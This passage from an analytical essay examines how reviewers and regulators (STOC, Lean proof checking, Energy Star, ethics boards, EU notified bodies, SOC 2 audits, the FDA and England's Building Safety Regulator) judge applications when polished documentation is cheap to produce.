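The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), one of the main conferences in theoretical computer science, has tried to deal directly with papers that take little effort to produce. It received about 800 submissions for each of its 2025 and 2026 editions. For 2027, its committee expected between 1,200 and 1,600, or perhaps many more without new limits, according to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*. STOC later posted a public list of 1,665 submissions. The committee reports that submissions to ICLR rose from 20,000 to 60,000 in a year.

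The committee is worried about authors' understanding as well as their prose. AI tools now help people solve important open problems without understanding the problem or why it matters, so a paper can be correct even if its authors can't answer basic questions about it. In response, the 2027 rules limit each author to five submissions. Papers are public from the start and carry their authors' names, so that authors must stand behind finished work. Authors must also submit a 20- to 30-minute video in which at least one of them explains the paper. Both authors and reviewers may use language models if they disclose it.

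The video is meant to replace a signal that now takes little effort to produce with one that still takes some. A person can post a machine-written paper without reading it, but explaining it for half an hour is harder. The video doesn't prove understanding, since an author could read out a machine-written script and a recording allows no questions. The committee treats it as supporting evidence, mainly for cases where reviewers suspect that the authors don't understand their own paper. Removing anonymity also lets a famous name sway reviewers, which is the drift that Kusumegi and colleagues fear.

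At the same time, the committee promises in the STOC call for papers to put "substantial weight on the quality of exposition" and warns that it may reject badly explained papers without full review. Rewarding clear writing can still make sense now that it is easy to produce, because a poor file can be informative even when a good one is not. In the earlier example of 100 AI systems, widespread writing help made a good file nearly useless as evidence, but a poor file was still four times as likely to come from an unsafe system as from a safe one. An unclear paper also uses up reviewers' time, which the committee is short of. The committee calls its rules experiments, and there are no results yet because authors will not learn its decisions until February 2027.

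### Proofs that a computer checks

In mathematics, reviewers can sometimes judge a result without relying on the prose at all. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published results by an unreleased model, which it announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The collection has 722 manuscripts in 372 groups, drawn from about 4,000 problems that the company gave the model, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026).

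Some of the manuscripts came with proofs that a computer can check. Two days after the release, Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI et les maths* (2026) counted 162 of the 722, or about 22%, as verified in Lean.

Lean is a programming language for mathematics. The author writes the theorem and every step of its proof in Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms and from what came before. If one step fails, the whole proof fails. The kernel never processes the manuscript's prose, so the quality of the writing can't affect whether the proof passes. In the signal model, w is 1, but only for the property that the kernel checks.

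Manuscripts without a formal proof in code still need a human reader. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*, reports OpenAI's warning that their results might contain mistakes.

Selective reporting also doesn't make a checked proof less reliable. OpenAI's model failed on most of the 4,000 problems, but those failures don't affect whether its successful proofs are correct. But if a developer ran 20 safety evaluations and reported only the two best, those results would be much weaker evidence, and a reviewer would need to know about the other 18.

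Someone must still judge whether the theorem in the code is the one the manuscript describes. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 is 0. Suppose a manuscript claims that one quantity is never smaller than another, and the code expresses this as the first minus the second never being negative. The kernel would accept the proof even if the manuscript's claim were false, because with this subtraction the statement is true of any two natural numbers. A definition that nothing satisfies causes a similar problem, because any statement about all the objects that satisfy it is then true.

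A reviewer of a checked proof therefore has to read the formal statement and the definitions behind it, and compare them with the claim in the paper. This is usually far less work than checking the proof, but the reviewer must know both the mathematics and the formal language. A reviewer who relies on the manuscript's description of what the code proves is still trusting the author's account. Most of an AI safety file cannot be reviewed this way, because nobody has a formal statement of what it would mean for a model to give a novice no real help with a weapon.

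## Certificates and audits granted on paper

A laboratory can measure how much electricity a refrigerator uses, which should make certifying one easier than judging a research paper. Many certifiers still decide from a form that the manufacturer has filled in. Investigators have tested some of them by applying for certification of products that don't exist, so any approval is an error.

### Twenty invented products

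Energy Star is a US government label for energy-efficient products. In 2009 it covered more than 40,000 models, from light bulbs to boilers, and buyers of some of them could claim tax credits or rebates. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal programmes for Congress, spent nine months investigating whether a company could get the label with made-up figures (*Energy Star Program*, 2010).

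Four fictitious manufacturers became Energy Star partners within two weeks. They had websites, rented mailboxes and mobile phones, but no factories. Nobody from the programme phoned them or visited their addresses, and they could download the logos before any of their products had been approved.

The investigators then submitted 20 products, with figures that met the requirements on paper. Energy Star certified 15, refused 2 and had not ruled on the other 3 when the investigation ended. It approved a computer monitor within 30 minutes and a refrigerator within a day. Real companies found two of the fake manufacturers through the programme's website and asked to buy from them.

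Some of the applications were obviously absurd. One was for a petrol-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator, which the form described as "easy on your electric bill, and surprisingly quiet". The investigators had submitted it through an online tool that alerted staff only to unusual data. Officials at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which ran the programme with the Department of Energy, told GAO that probably nobody had read the description, because the efficiency figures were plausible. Another application was for a room air cleaner, which was pictured on its manufacturer's website as a space heater with a feather duster and fly strips attached.

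The approved products had little in common except efficiency figures that met the specification. Good paperwork does not explain the approvals, since Energy Star certified the air cleaner without a required safety file number on its form and the printer without the required product literature in its application. Even implausible figures could pass. The dehumidifier was supposedly 20% more efficient than any similar product on the list. A reviewer asked whether that was right, and approved it after the investigators replied by email that it was.

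The two refusals had a different cause. Energy Star required outside verification for only 4 of the 20 products.

| How the reviewer could confirm the claim | Certified | Refused | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No outside verification required | 14 | 0 | 2 |
| Verification required, and the reviewer insisted on it | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Verification required, but the reviewer took the applicant's word | 1 | 0 | 0 |
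| Verification required, but no decision came | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The investigators claimed that a designated institute had tested their ventilating fan. Reviewers checked with the institute, learned that it had not, and refused the fan. They also refused the light bulb because it had no certification from a designated laboratory. The air cleaner also needed to pass a safety standard set by an outside laboratory, but the reviewer asked the manufacturer instead of the laboratory and accepted an email as proof.

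Seventeen decisions are too few for precise rates, but every invented product that got a decision without outside verification got a certificate. An honest maker of an efficient product can't do better, so the certificate doesn't help distinguish honest applicants from invented ones.

Self-certification may still work reasonably well if most applicants are honest, because an honest manufacturer whose refrigerator misses the standard will not apply. Unlike real companies, GAO's investigators did not risk prosecution or damage to a brand. Officials argued that the criminal penalty for false statements deterred real companies, although the warning on the forms cited the wrong part of the US legal code. They also pointed out that competitors test each other's products and that the programme tests some models already on sale, but GAO did not examine those later checks. Its results therefore show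 how easily a fraudulent applicant could get a label, but not how many real labelled products fell short.

In December 2009, before GAO published its report, the agencies had announced plans for more independent testing. The report's publication seems to have hurried them. *Energy Star Beefs Up Requirements and Enforcement* (Wendt, 2010) reports that they had stopped self-certification and automated approval by April 10, 2010, about two weeks after the report's release. Staff now had to review every product, and manufacturers had to back their test results with reports from independent laboratories. The Department of Energy also began testing about 200 models itself, according to Government Executive's *Energy Star program comes under attack*. Staff review would probably have stopped the alarm clock, but only laboratory testing would have stopped the refrigerator, because nothing in its file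 looked wrong.

### One study plan, three ethics boards

A year earlier, GAO had tested the ethics boards that must review and approve trials of experimental drugs and devices in the United States before researchers try them on people. Some of these boards are private companies. Kutz (2009), in *Human Subjects Research*, told Congress that his investigators sent three of them a plan for testing a made-up device, supposedly meant to help women heal after surgery. The device matched several of the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) examples of significant-risk devices.

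The investigators had no expertise in the subject. They assembled the plan from material on the internet, left parts of it deliberately vague, and forged a CV and a medical licence for the lead researcher. One board approved the plan unanimously and described the device in its minutes as "probably very safe". The other two boards rejected the plan. An employee of one called it "junk", and a board member at the other called it the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board".

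Kutz's test shows how much a decision can depend on the reviewer when the file stays much the same. The two boards that refused the plan asked for things it mentioned but did not include. One asked for the results of earlier animal tests. The other asked for the diagram on which the surgeon would record incisions, and also asked when and where the study would take place. The board that approved the plan had read about the same animal tests but never asked for the results. It did ask the investigators to rewrite the consent form at a fifth-grade reading level, which they did using medical information from the internet.

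The boards that refused dealt with the applicant only by email, so they had no special access. Their requests worked because an honest company would have had the animal results on file, while the investigators would have had to invent them. GAO's team decided it lacked the technical knowledge and resources to do that, and withdrew. Asking for the underlying record thus restored the extra difficulty of applying dishonestly.

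Still, none of the three boards questioned the forged CV or licence. The two careful ones recognised only that the plan was bad, so a forger who knew enough medicine to design a sensible study might have got past them too.

GAO picked only three boards, all with relatively light paperwork, so they can't represent the whole system. But a real applicant can also choose which boards to try. If each board independently approved a bad plan one time in three, an applicant who could try three boards in turn would get an approval about 70% of the time, even though each board would refuse most bad plans.

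Coast IRB, the board that approved the device, announced in April 2009 that it would close once other boards had taken over its studies, according to Relias Media's *IRB seals fate by approving fake protocol in federal sting*. BioWorld reported that Coast had defended its record by saying that no real sponsor had ever defrauded it and that no patient in a trial it reviewed had suffered serious physical harm. The claim about harm matters because GAO tested for carelessness, not injuries. The claim about fraud is weaker, since a board that does not check what applicants tell it may not find out when one has lied.

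### Approvals that depend on other approvals

Coast asked so little about risk because the investigators had told it that the FDA had already cleared the device as substantially equivalent to one on the market. According to its minutes, the board took this as evidence that no further risk assessment was necessary. The board could have checked the FDA's online database, which listed no such clearance.

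GAO's team then invented an ethics board, advertised it with the slogan "Fast Approval!", and registered it online with the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). A real company asked the board to add a clinic to a trial involving invasive surgery. The investigators also named the board as the reviewer when they applied for an HHS assurance, which a research organisation needs before it can get the department's funding for studies on people. HHS approved the application, and the fake device company put the assurance number on its website. Representatives of one board that refused the device later said the number had given the company credibility.

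HHS officials told GAO that they check only whether such applications are complete and meet minimum standards, not whether they are true. Three employees handled about 600 registrations and applications a month, or roughly ten each per working day. Even with more staff, the officials would not have thought closer checks worthwhile, because they expected a later funding application to expose any fraud. Each reviewer could therefore point to another who was supposed to have checked. Someone who finds an approval in a file can ask who examined the product itself and what they examined.

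European rules for medical devices allowed a similar shortcut. *From embodiment to evidence* explains that private companies called notified bodies approve implants in Europe, and that the manufacturer both pays the notified body and compiles the evidence. *Notified bodies* (Cohen, 2012) contrasts this with the United States, where the FDA decides whether a company may sell a device.

In a 2012 investigation by the *BMJ* and *The Telegraph*, undercover reporters approached several notified bodies about a fake all-metal hip implant. Two Turkish bodies offered to loosen their requirements to speed up approval, according to Fierce Biotech's *EU notified bodies accused of improperly competing for device business*. Another body, SGS, replied that its technical review would have found the hip's problems and kept it from being approved. That may be true, as the reporters tested only what SGS's staff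 told a potential customer, which is weaker evidence than a completed review like Coast's.

In 2003, DePuy, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, introduced two versions of the ASR, an all-metal hip implant. *Precaution, governance and the failure of medical implants*, which traces the ASR's later failure in patients, reports that both versions reached the European market through a claim of substantial equivalence to an existing implant. The FDA did not approve the version that resurfaces the joint. The European approval was unsafe, but polished documentation was not obviously the cause. The rules allowed the manufacturer to rely on another product's record where a reviewer might have wanted tests of the new one.

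After the undercover reports, the British health secretary promised to fix what he called a "completely unacceptable weakness". The number of notified bodies under the old European rules fell from 75 to 58 over several years. *The need for action by evaluators and decision makers in Europe* records that only 11 had qualified under stricter new rules by February 2020. Having fewer certifiers leaves manufacturers less room to shop around, but it doesn't prove that the remaining ones examine devices better.

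### Allegations about automated compliance

Software now helps companies produce the evidence they need for certificates. A business that handles other firms' data usually has to show customers a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm gives its opinion on the business's security controls. Collecting the evidence used to take months of spreadsheets and screenshots. Delve, a start-up founded by two MIT students in 2023, promised to do it in days with AI. It reached a valuation of $300 million and, by its own count, more than 1,700 customers.

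In March 2026, an anonymous author who claimed to work for one of those customers accused Delve of fraud. DeepDelver (2026) alleges in *Delve* that the company wrote auditors' conclusions for them and that the audit firms signed without checking. According to the same account, the software supplied minutes of board meetings that had never happened and gave every customer the same ten risks to adopt as its risk assessment. DeepDelver also says that the software produced a public page of security measures before the customer had done any work, and that this page listed a penetration test (a simulated attack on a company's systems) that nobody had carried out.

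DeepDelver presents the customers as partly at fault. The author's company adopted security policies it knew were inaccurate because it lacked the time to rewrite them. It had doubts about whether the process could pass an audit, but set them aside when Delve kept naming well-known companies that had used it. If the account is accurate, other customers' certificates reassured the company much as the assurance number reassured the ethics board.

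Delve denies the accusations. In its *Response to Misleading Claims*, the company said that independent, licensed auditors test the controls and issue the final reports. It said the minutes and policies were templates that customers are responsible for correcting, and that reports overlap because companies adopt standard sets of controls. In *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, Kaushik later attributed the leaked material behind the posts to a cyberattack and called the posts a smear campaign. He conceded that Delve had grown fast and "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". The company offered customers free repeat audits, removed some audit firms from its network and halted any automation that involved audits.

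These concessions do not establish fraud, since a company might take the same steps to calm worried customers. The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) reported that Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed Delve, removed it from its directory. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reported that several customers announced they were moving to rivals. These were business decisions and do not establish fraud either. In late May, Chio's *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How* (2026) still described the accusations as allegations.

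DeepDelver makes the disputed claim that conclusions existed before any independent examination. In Delve's own description of its process, a draft report that customers can edit also comes before the auditors' tests. A draft that only described the company and its controls would be harmless. If it already contained the results, the auditor would be approving a file rather than gathering evidence. Reviewers who rely on outside auditors could not tell from the finished report which had happened.

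IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) points out that companies that relied on flawed audits may bear the liability. Some of Delve's customers handle health records, so they could break federal privacy law while believing they were complying with it.

### Reading several files side by side

Accountants can look for such problems without settling what happened at Delve. In peer review, accountants from outside a firm inspect samples of its work. In May 2026, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) warned these reviewers that some firms were relying too heavily on compliance software. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* describes the warning, which does not name Delve.

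The institute advises that inspecting a single SOC 2 file is often not enough. When there are signs of trouble, such as an audit that finished implausibly fast, the institute suggests that the inspector pull several files, often about five, from different partners at the firm and compare them with one another and with the previous year's reports. If the risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical, the firm has not tailored its work to each client, and the audits do not meet professional standards.

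Delve argues that overlap is normal, and two companies may well adopt the same list of controls. But a firm that stores medical records and one that makes games face different risks, so an auditor who had looked at both should not have written the same risk assessment for each. Each report could seem thorough when read alone, and the fault would appear only when someone compared them.

Comparing the wording of audit reports will probably become less useful, because an AI model can easily reword the same report for every client. Inspectors will learn more by comparing which items the auditors sampled, which tests they ran, how long they took and what they found. An official who receives Model Reports from several AI developers could make similar comparisons, and also check whether a developer's risk analysis changes when its models change.

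The US board that oversees audits of public companies found significantly fewer cases in its 2025 inspections where an audit firm lacked enough evidence for its opinion, according to Journal of Accountancy. Auditors may have gathered better evidence. They may also have recorded their work better, which could improve the results because inspectors rely heavily on the auditors' own working papers. The distinction between better evidence and better records will soon matter for AI as well, because the AICPA is piloting a certification for AI systems with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and expects to launch it fully in early 2027.

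## Drug approvals and the experience of the applicant

Like Energy Star before its reforms, the FDA relies on the manufacturer's application and normally doesn't run its own trials of a new drug. But it checks much of the application against other records, and studies of its refusals show how often the problem was the application rather than the drug.

### What the FDA checks for itself

Within 60 days of receiving an application, the FDA decides whether it is complete enough to review. *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters* (Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021) found that the agency turned away 98 of 2,475 applications at this stage between 2008 and 2017. The FDA gave 644 reasons in its letters, of which only 100 concerned legal requirements or how the company had organised the application. The rest were scientific, and mostly concerned missing information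 about safety, efficacy or manufacturing. Four companies used their right to insist on a full review, and the FDA approved none of their drugs.

An application that passes this check contains data on each patient in the trials as well as the company's summaries. FDA statisticians can therefore repeat the company's analyses and try others, for instance by leaving out a doubtful clinic. They don't have to rely on the company's interpretation of the data, but their analyses can't show that the data are genuine. To check that, the agency sends inspectors to compare the data with patients' original records. In *A 7-Year Analysis of the U.S. FDA Good Clinical Practice Inspection Outcomes*, McGuire, Sellers and Muldowney (2025) count 2,836 inspections of trial conduct from 2017 to 2023. The agency also sends inspectors to factories.

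*Concordance between European medicine agency good clinical practice inspections and medical literature* lists 26 studies in which European inspectors found problems that affected the reliability of the data. The *New England Journal of Medicine* had published six of them and *The Lancet* two. In a trial of the antibiotic ceftobiprole, inspectors visited four sites and recommended excluding the data from two. A journal's reviewers could hardly have discovered the problems at those sites from a manuscript. An invented product, like the fake hip implant that reporters took to European certifiers, would have no trial sites to visit.

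In contentious cases, the FDA usually asks a committee of outside experts for advice. It then sends either an approval or a *complete response letter*, which explains why it can't approve the application in its current form.

| Step | What the FDA relies on | Independent of the company's account? |
|---|---|---|
| Filing check | The contents of the application | No |
| Reanalysis | The company's data on each patient | Partly: the FDA chooses the methods, but the data are the company's |
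| Inspection of trial sites | Patients' original records | Yes |
| Inspection of factories | The production process and its records | Largely |
| Advisory committee | Presentations by the company and by FDA reviewers | Partly |
| Decision letter | All of the above | Partly |

Even an inspector can check only the trials the company chose to run. The FDA has some influence over that choice, because it often meets with companies before their final trials to discuss the design.

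### Why the FDA turns drugs down

Sacks, Shamsuddin and Yasinskaya (2014), in *Scientific and Regulatory Reasons for Delay and Denial of FDA Approval*, examined the FDA's letters and reviews for 302 new drugs that companies first submitted between October 2000 and September 2012. The FDA approved 151 (50%) at the first attempt and had approved 222 (73.5%) by mid-2013. An earlier FDA-commissioned study, Booz Allen Hamilton's *Independent Evaluation of FDA's First Cycle Review Performance* (2006), counted 61 significant deficiencies in 37 applications that failed at the first attempt. The periods overlap, so the two studies share some drugs.

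The table groups their main findings by type of problem. One drug could have several problems. Sacks and colleagues counted labelling and manufacturing problems only for the 23 drugs with satisfactory safety and efficacy.

| Problem | Sacks and colleagues (151 refused drugs) | Booz Allen Hamilton (61 deficiencies) |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or unclear documentation | 4 with labelling problems alone | 6 in the format of the application |
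| Weak evidence | 24 with an uncertain dose, 20 with unsuitable outcome measures, 11 tested on the wrong patients | 17 in trial design, 3 in execution |
| Conflicting results | 20 between outcome measures, 17 between trials, sites or groups of patients | Not counted separately |
| A drug that did not work well enough or seemed unsafe | 20 less effective than standard treatment, 11 with more deaths than the comparison treatment | 23 missed efficacy or safety goals |
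| Manufacturing | 19 | 12 |

Documentation was rarely the deciding problem. None of the 37 applications in the Booz Allen Hamilton study failed because of its format alone. All six format problems occurred alongside a problem with safety, efficacy or manufacturing. They included untranslated documents and information that reviewers couldn't find.

Weak evidence was much more common. If a company measured the wrong outcome or never established the right dose, rewriting the application would not help. But the drug might still be good, and Sacks and colleagues stress that the FDA turns down many drugs because it can't tell whether they are safe and effective. Conflicting results are harder to classify, because they could come from a weak drug or from a badly run trial.

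Documentation matters more when regulators already know that a drug works. *An Evaluation of US Food and Drug Administration's Program* looked at applications to supply HIV drugs to poorer countries, many of them for generics. Manufacturing and chemistry made up 44% of the reasons for refusal, labelling 23%, and facility inspections 20%.

These studies rely on the reasons that FDA reviewers gave, but reviewers might not notice when good writing influences them. The economists who rated edited papers more highly barely noticed the better writing. Refusal letters also can't show whether a good file helped a bad drug through, because an approved drug doesn't get one. The outcomes are somewhat reassuring. Sacks and colleagues report that, of all the drugs approved in their 12-year period, companies withdrew only one for safety reasons, the painkiller valdecoxib. But withdrawal is a crude measure,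 because the FDA often responds to newly discovered risks by changing the label, and the most recent drugs had been on sale for less than a year when the study ended.

### The letters published since 2025

Until recently, outsiders saw few refusal letters for drugs that the agency had not later approved. They had to rely on the companies' accounts, which left out a great deal. According to The Pharma Letter's *BMJ study shows pharma companies routinely fail to publicly acknowledge reason*, the agency asked for new clinical trials in 32 of the 61 letters in one study, but only 59% of the corresponding press releases mentioned this.

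In July 2025, the FDA published more than 200 complete response letters about applications from 2020 to 2024. All of them concerned products that it later approved (Eglovitch, 2025, *FDA publishes 200 complete response letters in transparency effort*). The FDA then released 89 letters about pending or withdrawn applications and promised to publish new ones promptly. It stopped publishing them in April 2026, after an anonymous drug company filed a petition, and resumed in July.

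The consulting firm RSM has analysed more than 300 of the FDA's refusal letters. Among the 219 products that the FDA later approved, manufacturing was the most common reason for refusal, accounting for 90 letters (41%). These products are not a fair sample, because the FDA published letters for approved products first. Drugs with manufacturing problems are probably overrepresented, since a factory is easier to fix than a drug that doesn't work.

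*Clinical evidence deficiencies drive CHMP negative opinions and pre-opinion withdrawals*, a European study of applications from 2021 to 2025, found a similar pattern. Deficient clinical evidence was the main reason for formal refusals. Manufacturing problems appeared in about half of the applications that companies withdrew before a decision, roughly twice the rate among refusals. The study suggests that these companies withdrew because they couldn't fix their manufacturing processes in the time allowed for review.

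More applications now seem to succeed at the first attempt. For applications filed in fiscal 2024, the FDA reports first-round approval of 76% of priority applications, which cover drugs that promise a significant improvement for a serious condition, and 68% of standard ones. In the study by Sacks and colleagues, the rates were 68% and 40%. But the recent figures are preliminary and may cover a wider range of products. The FDA's rate for standard applications filed a year earlier was only 56%.

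### What changes between refusal and approval

When the FDA refuses a drug and later approves it, comparing the two applications can show whether the file caused the refusal. The active ingredient normally stays the same, so something else must have changed. If only the description changed, the original file caused a false refusal.

The figures that Sacks and colleagues give are enough to work out how often each kind of refusal ended in approval by mid-2013.

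| Reason for the first refusal | Drugs refused | Later approved |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing or labelling only | 23 | 19 (83%) |
| Safety only | 39 | 24 (62%) |
| Efficacy only | 48 | 15 (31%) |
| Both safety and efficacy | 41 | 13 (32%) |
| All refusals | 151 | 71 (47%) |

The 19 drugs in the first row are the most likely to have been sound drugs held back by something other than safety or efficacy. But most of them had a manufacturing problem, which is a fault in the product rather than in its description. At most 6 of the 71 later approvals followed a refusal in which labelling was a deciding problem but safety and efficacy were not.

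Sacks and colleagues note that label warnings and risk-management programmes can sometimes deal with a safety problem without a change to the drug. Companies can also seek approval for a narrower use. In the Booz Allen Hamilton study, one company stopped proposing its drug as a first treatment and asked for approval only for patients who had already tried something else. Another split its application and won approval for the group of patients in whom the drug worked best. Both made these changes during the first review and avoided a refusal.

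Booz Allen Hamilton found that the FDA approved some drugs before companies had resolved all the deficiencies in the first refusal letter. The agency turned those still unresolved at the second review into commitments to do further work after approval. In those cases, neither the drug nor the evidence had fully met the original objection.

Recent refusals have led to different next steps. The FDA asked PTC for a new trial of its drug vatiquinone, according to Citeline's *Complete Response Letters*. Stealth instead sought accelerated approval for elamipretide, a faster route that the FDA had suggested in its refusal letter. Pink Sheet's *US FDA Inconsistency* reports that Saol can't run another trial of its drug for an extremely rare disorder, so it hopes to persuade the agency with new analyses of existing data. If Saol succeeds without new trial data, the approval will have depended on how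 the company analysed and presented its existing evidence.

Drugs approved after an initial refusal usually take so long to win approval that their problems are unlikely to be just paperwork. The 71 such drugs in the study by Sacks and colleagues took a median of 435 days from first refusal to approval. The fastest took 47 days, too short for a substantial new trial, and the slowest took six and a half years. In RSM's more recent sample, the median was 1.5 years, and more than 21 months for products refused mainly over manufacturing.

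None of these studies measures how the delay affected patients' health. If a drug would have helped 10,000 new patients a year, a delay of 435 days means that about 12,000 patients went without it. How much this harmed them depends on what else they could take. Of the 151 drugs refused at first, 117 had a standard review, so the FDA did not expect them to be a significant improvement for a serious condition. The refusals also kept some bad drugs away from patients. By the end of the study, the agency had not approved any of the 11 drugs with higher death rates.

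### Why experienced companies do better

A company's experience with regulators appears to matter, even if documentation rarely decides a refusal. In the Booz Allen Hamilton study, companies that already had an approved drug succeeded at the first attempt 51% of the time, compared with 30% for newcomers. The sample was too small for statistical tests, but European studies also find large differences.

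*Scientific advice and its impact on marketing authorisation application reviews* (Regnström, 2017) reports that, for European applications decided between 2004 and 2007, the odds of approval were about three times as high for larger companies (odds ratio 2.96). *A Decade of Marketing Authorization Applications of Anticancer Drugs* reports that 93% of applications from medium-sized and large companies received a positive opinion, compared with 40% of those from small companies. The 40% figure is based on about ten applications.

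The most dramatic result comes from a study of drugs for rare diseases by Heemstra, de Vrueh and colleagues (2008), *Predictors of orphan drug approval in the European Union*. The odds of authorisation were 17.3 times as high if the company had another authorised drug for a rare disease (95% confidence interval 5.6 to 53.1). However, the comparison group was drugs without an authorisation, not drugs that regulators had refused. At least 43 of the 60 were still in development, and hardly any had reached the application stage. Heemstra and colleagues also recorded each company's experience at the end of the study, so a later success could count as earlier experience. Their result shows that experienced companies are more likely to get a drug to market, but it is little evidence of how regulators treat the applications they receive.

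Experienced companies may write better applications, choose better drugs or run better trials. FDA reviewers told Booz Allen Hamilton that newcomers' unfamiliarity with the rules led to poor submissions. Experience in the same area of medicine made no further difference, as one would expect if knowing how to deal with the FDA mattered more than knowing the disease. But companies that met the agency to discuss their final trials had a first-round approval rate of 52%, compared with 29% for those that didn't. For the later meetings, which dealt mostly with the format of the application, the rates were 47% with a meeting and 33% without. Help with the trials thus seems to have mattered more than help with the application, although companies that ask for meetings may differ in other ways.

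There is less evidence on the choice of drugs. Drugs that companies licensed from others did better than those they developed themselves, possibly because buyers examine a drug closely before paying for it. Large companies can also afford to abandon weak candidates early. But none of these studies measured how good a drug was before its trials, so they can't show how much of the advantage comes from choosing well.

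The best evidence on trials is *Impact of scientific advice from the European Medicines Agency* (Hofer et al., 2015), which covers 118 applications from companies that had asked the agency, which evaluates medicines for the EU, about their trial plans. The agency had found 79 of the plans inadequate. When companies changed these plans as advised, 43 of 50 applications succeeded (86%), compared with 12 of 29 (41%) when they didn't. Companies that corrected an inadequate plan did about as well as those whose plan had been acceptable from the start, 84% of whom succeeded.

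Asking for advice was not enough by itself, since among all 232 applications in the period, 74% of those with relevant advice succeeded, compared with 70% of the rest. *Trends in oncology marketing applications in the European Union* found that 92% of recent applications for cancer drugs had received advice, so reviewers can learn almost nothing from knowing that an applicant asked for it.

This seems to favour better trials as the explanation, because Hofer and colleagues defined compliance by the main outcome measure, the comparison treatment and the statistics. But companies that ignored the advice also received more major objections on matters it did not cover. They averaged 4.25 on manufacturing quality and laboratory research, compared with 1.64 for companies that followed it. The difference was much smaller for efficacy, at 3.91 against 2.66. Companies that follow advice on trials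 evidently do other things better too, so part of their success probably comes from general competence or more money.

The advisers may also favour companies that listen to them. Regnström explains that some members of the group that drafts the advice also sit on the committee that judges the application. The advice also reflects the standards that the committee will apply. The European Ombudsman's *Decision in strategic inquiry OI/7/2017/KR* examined these contacts between the agency and companies. Since the advice concerns real features of a trial, following it can both improve the evidence and please the reviewers, and we can't tell from approval rates how much each contributed.

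Approval rates cannot show whether experienced applicants choose better drugs or run better trials, because approval requires both a drug that works and a trial that shows it. Researchers could make some progress by following drugs that one company sells to another after a refusal, since the molecule stays the same while the applicant changes. To isolate the effect of the writing, they could give reviewers two versions of an application with identical data, as Feld and colleagues did with economics papers.

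AI may provide another test of why newcomers are less likely than experienced companies to win approval in the first round. Language models can now draft much of an application, and the FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 on AI in drug development did not cover this use. In June 2025, the agency also gave its own staff an AI tool, Elsa, to help them read, write and summarise documents. If newcomers' main disadvantage is in writing applications, the gap should shrink as these tools spread, but if it comes from weaker drugs or trials, most of it will remain.

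## Building permits and the quality of the application

A building regulator has to judge a design before anyone has built it, whereas a drug regulator can study data on patients who have taken the drug. In England, the government created the Building Safety Regulator after the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in London in 2017. The regulator makes two decisions about each *higher-risk building*, which is usually a block of flats or a hospital at least 18 metres or seven storeys tall.

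The regulator makes its first decision at *gateway 2*, before construction. It assesses whether the design complies with the Building Regulations, whether the arrangements for managing the project are adequate and whether the team is competent, according to BCIS's *Latest building control approval application data* (2026). At *gateway 3*, before anyone can use the building, the applicant must show that the finished work complies and that the building is safe to occupy. Refurbishments and the replacement of dangerous cladding also go through these gateways.

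The reported approval rate at gateway 2 rose from 32% of 698 decisions in the 12 weeks ending January 23, 2026, to 92% of 403 decisions in the 12 weeks ending November 1. Over half of the increase comes from a change in what the regulator counts, so it overstates any improvement in the applications.

### How the regulator counts approvals

The January figure covered every application the Building Safety Regulator had closed. According to its *Building control approval application data November 2025 to January 2026* (2026), the regulator approved 32%, rejected 15% and returned 39% as invalid, while applicants withdrew 13%. An invalid application lacks basic safety information, and the regulator normally returns it within about a week.

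In its *Building control approval application data* (2026) for February, the Building Safety Regulator announced that, in response to feedback, it would exclude invalid applications from its percentages. A month later it was also excluding withdrawn ones. On this basis, the Building Safety Regulator (2026) reported that it had approved 67% of 284 applications in the 12 weeks to March 29. The January figure would have been 68% on the same basis, so the apparent doubling of the approval rate was entirely due to the new method.

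| 12 weeks to | Reported rate | Number it is based on | Share of approvals and rejections | Share of all closed applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 24, 2025 | 31% | 578 | 62% | 31% |
| December 22, 2025 | 34% | 727 | 67% | 34% |
| January 23, 2026 | 32% | 698 | 68% | 32% |
| March 29 | 67% | 284 | 67% | 31% |
| May 1 | 71% | 323 | 71% | 37% |
| May 30 | 75% | 358 | 75% | 36% |
| June 28 | 77% | 368 | 77% | about 40% |
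| August 1 | 82% | 340 | 82% | 44% |
| August 31 | 84% | 340 | 84% | not known |
| October 5 | 87% | 378 | 87% | not known |
| November 1 | 92% | 403 | 92% | not known |

The last two columns each use one method throughout. Many of the periods overlap, so neighbouring rows share some decisions. The table leaves out February, when the regulator excluded invalid applications but not withdrawn ones, and that month's percentages added up to only 87%.

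The figures to May 1 come from the Smoke Control Association's *Latest data reveals delays at Gateway Two* (2026). For the 12 weeks to August 1, the trade body FIS (2026) reports that the regulator approved 82% of the 340 applications it decided, but that another 300 were invalid or withdrawn. About 44% of all 640 were therefore approved. Of the 300 invalid or withdrawn applications, 257 were for internal refurbishments. The regulator approved 77% of the refurbishment applications it decided, but only about 30% of all those it closed.

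Neither method is clearly right. If the regulator returns an incomplete application and later approves a complete one for the same building, the last column includes one success and one failure. The reported rate includes only the success, but it also leaves out applicants who gave up. The regulator could resolve this by following each project to its final outcome. It has not published a total for invalid and withdrawn applications since August. If there were 300 again in the latest period, it would have approved 53% of all the applications it closed.

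An earlier headline was misleading for another reason. The Building Safety Regulator's *Building Control Approval application data* (2025) for November 2025 announced a record number of decisions and an approval rate of 73%, but that rate appears to cover only 40 older applications for new buildings. The regulator's more detailed *Building control approval application data August to November 2025* (2025) gives a rate of 31% for all 578 applications.

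### Why the approval rate may have risen

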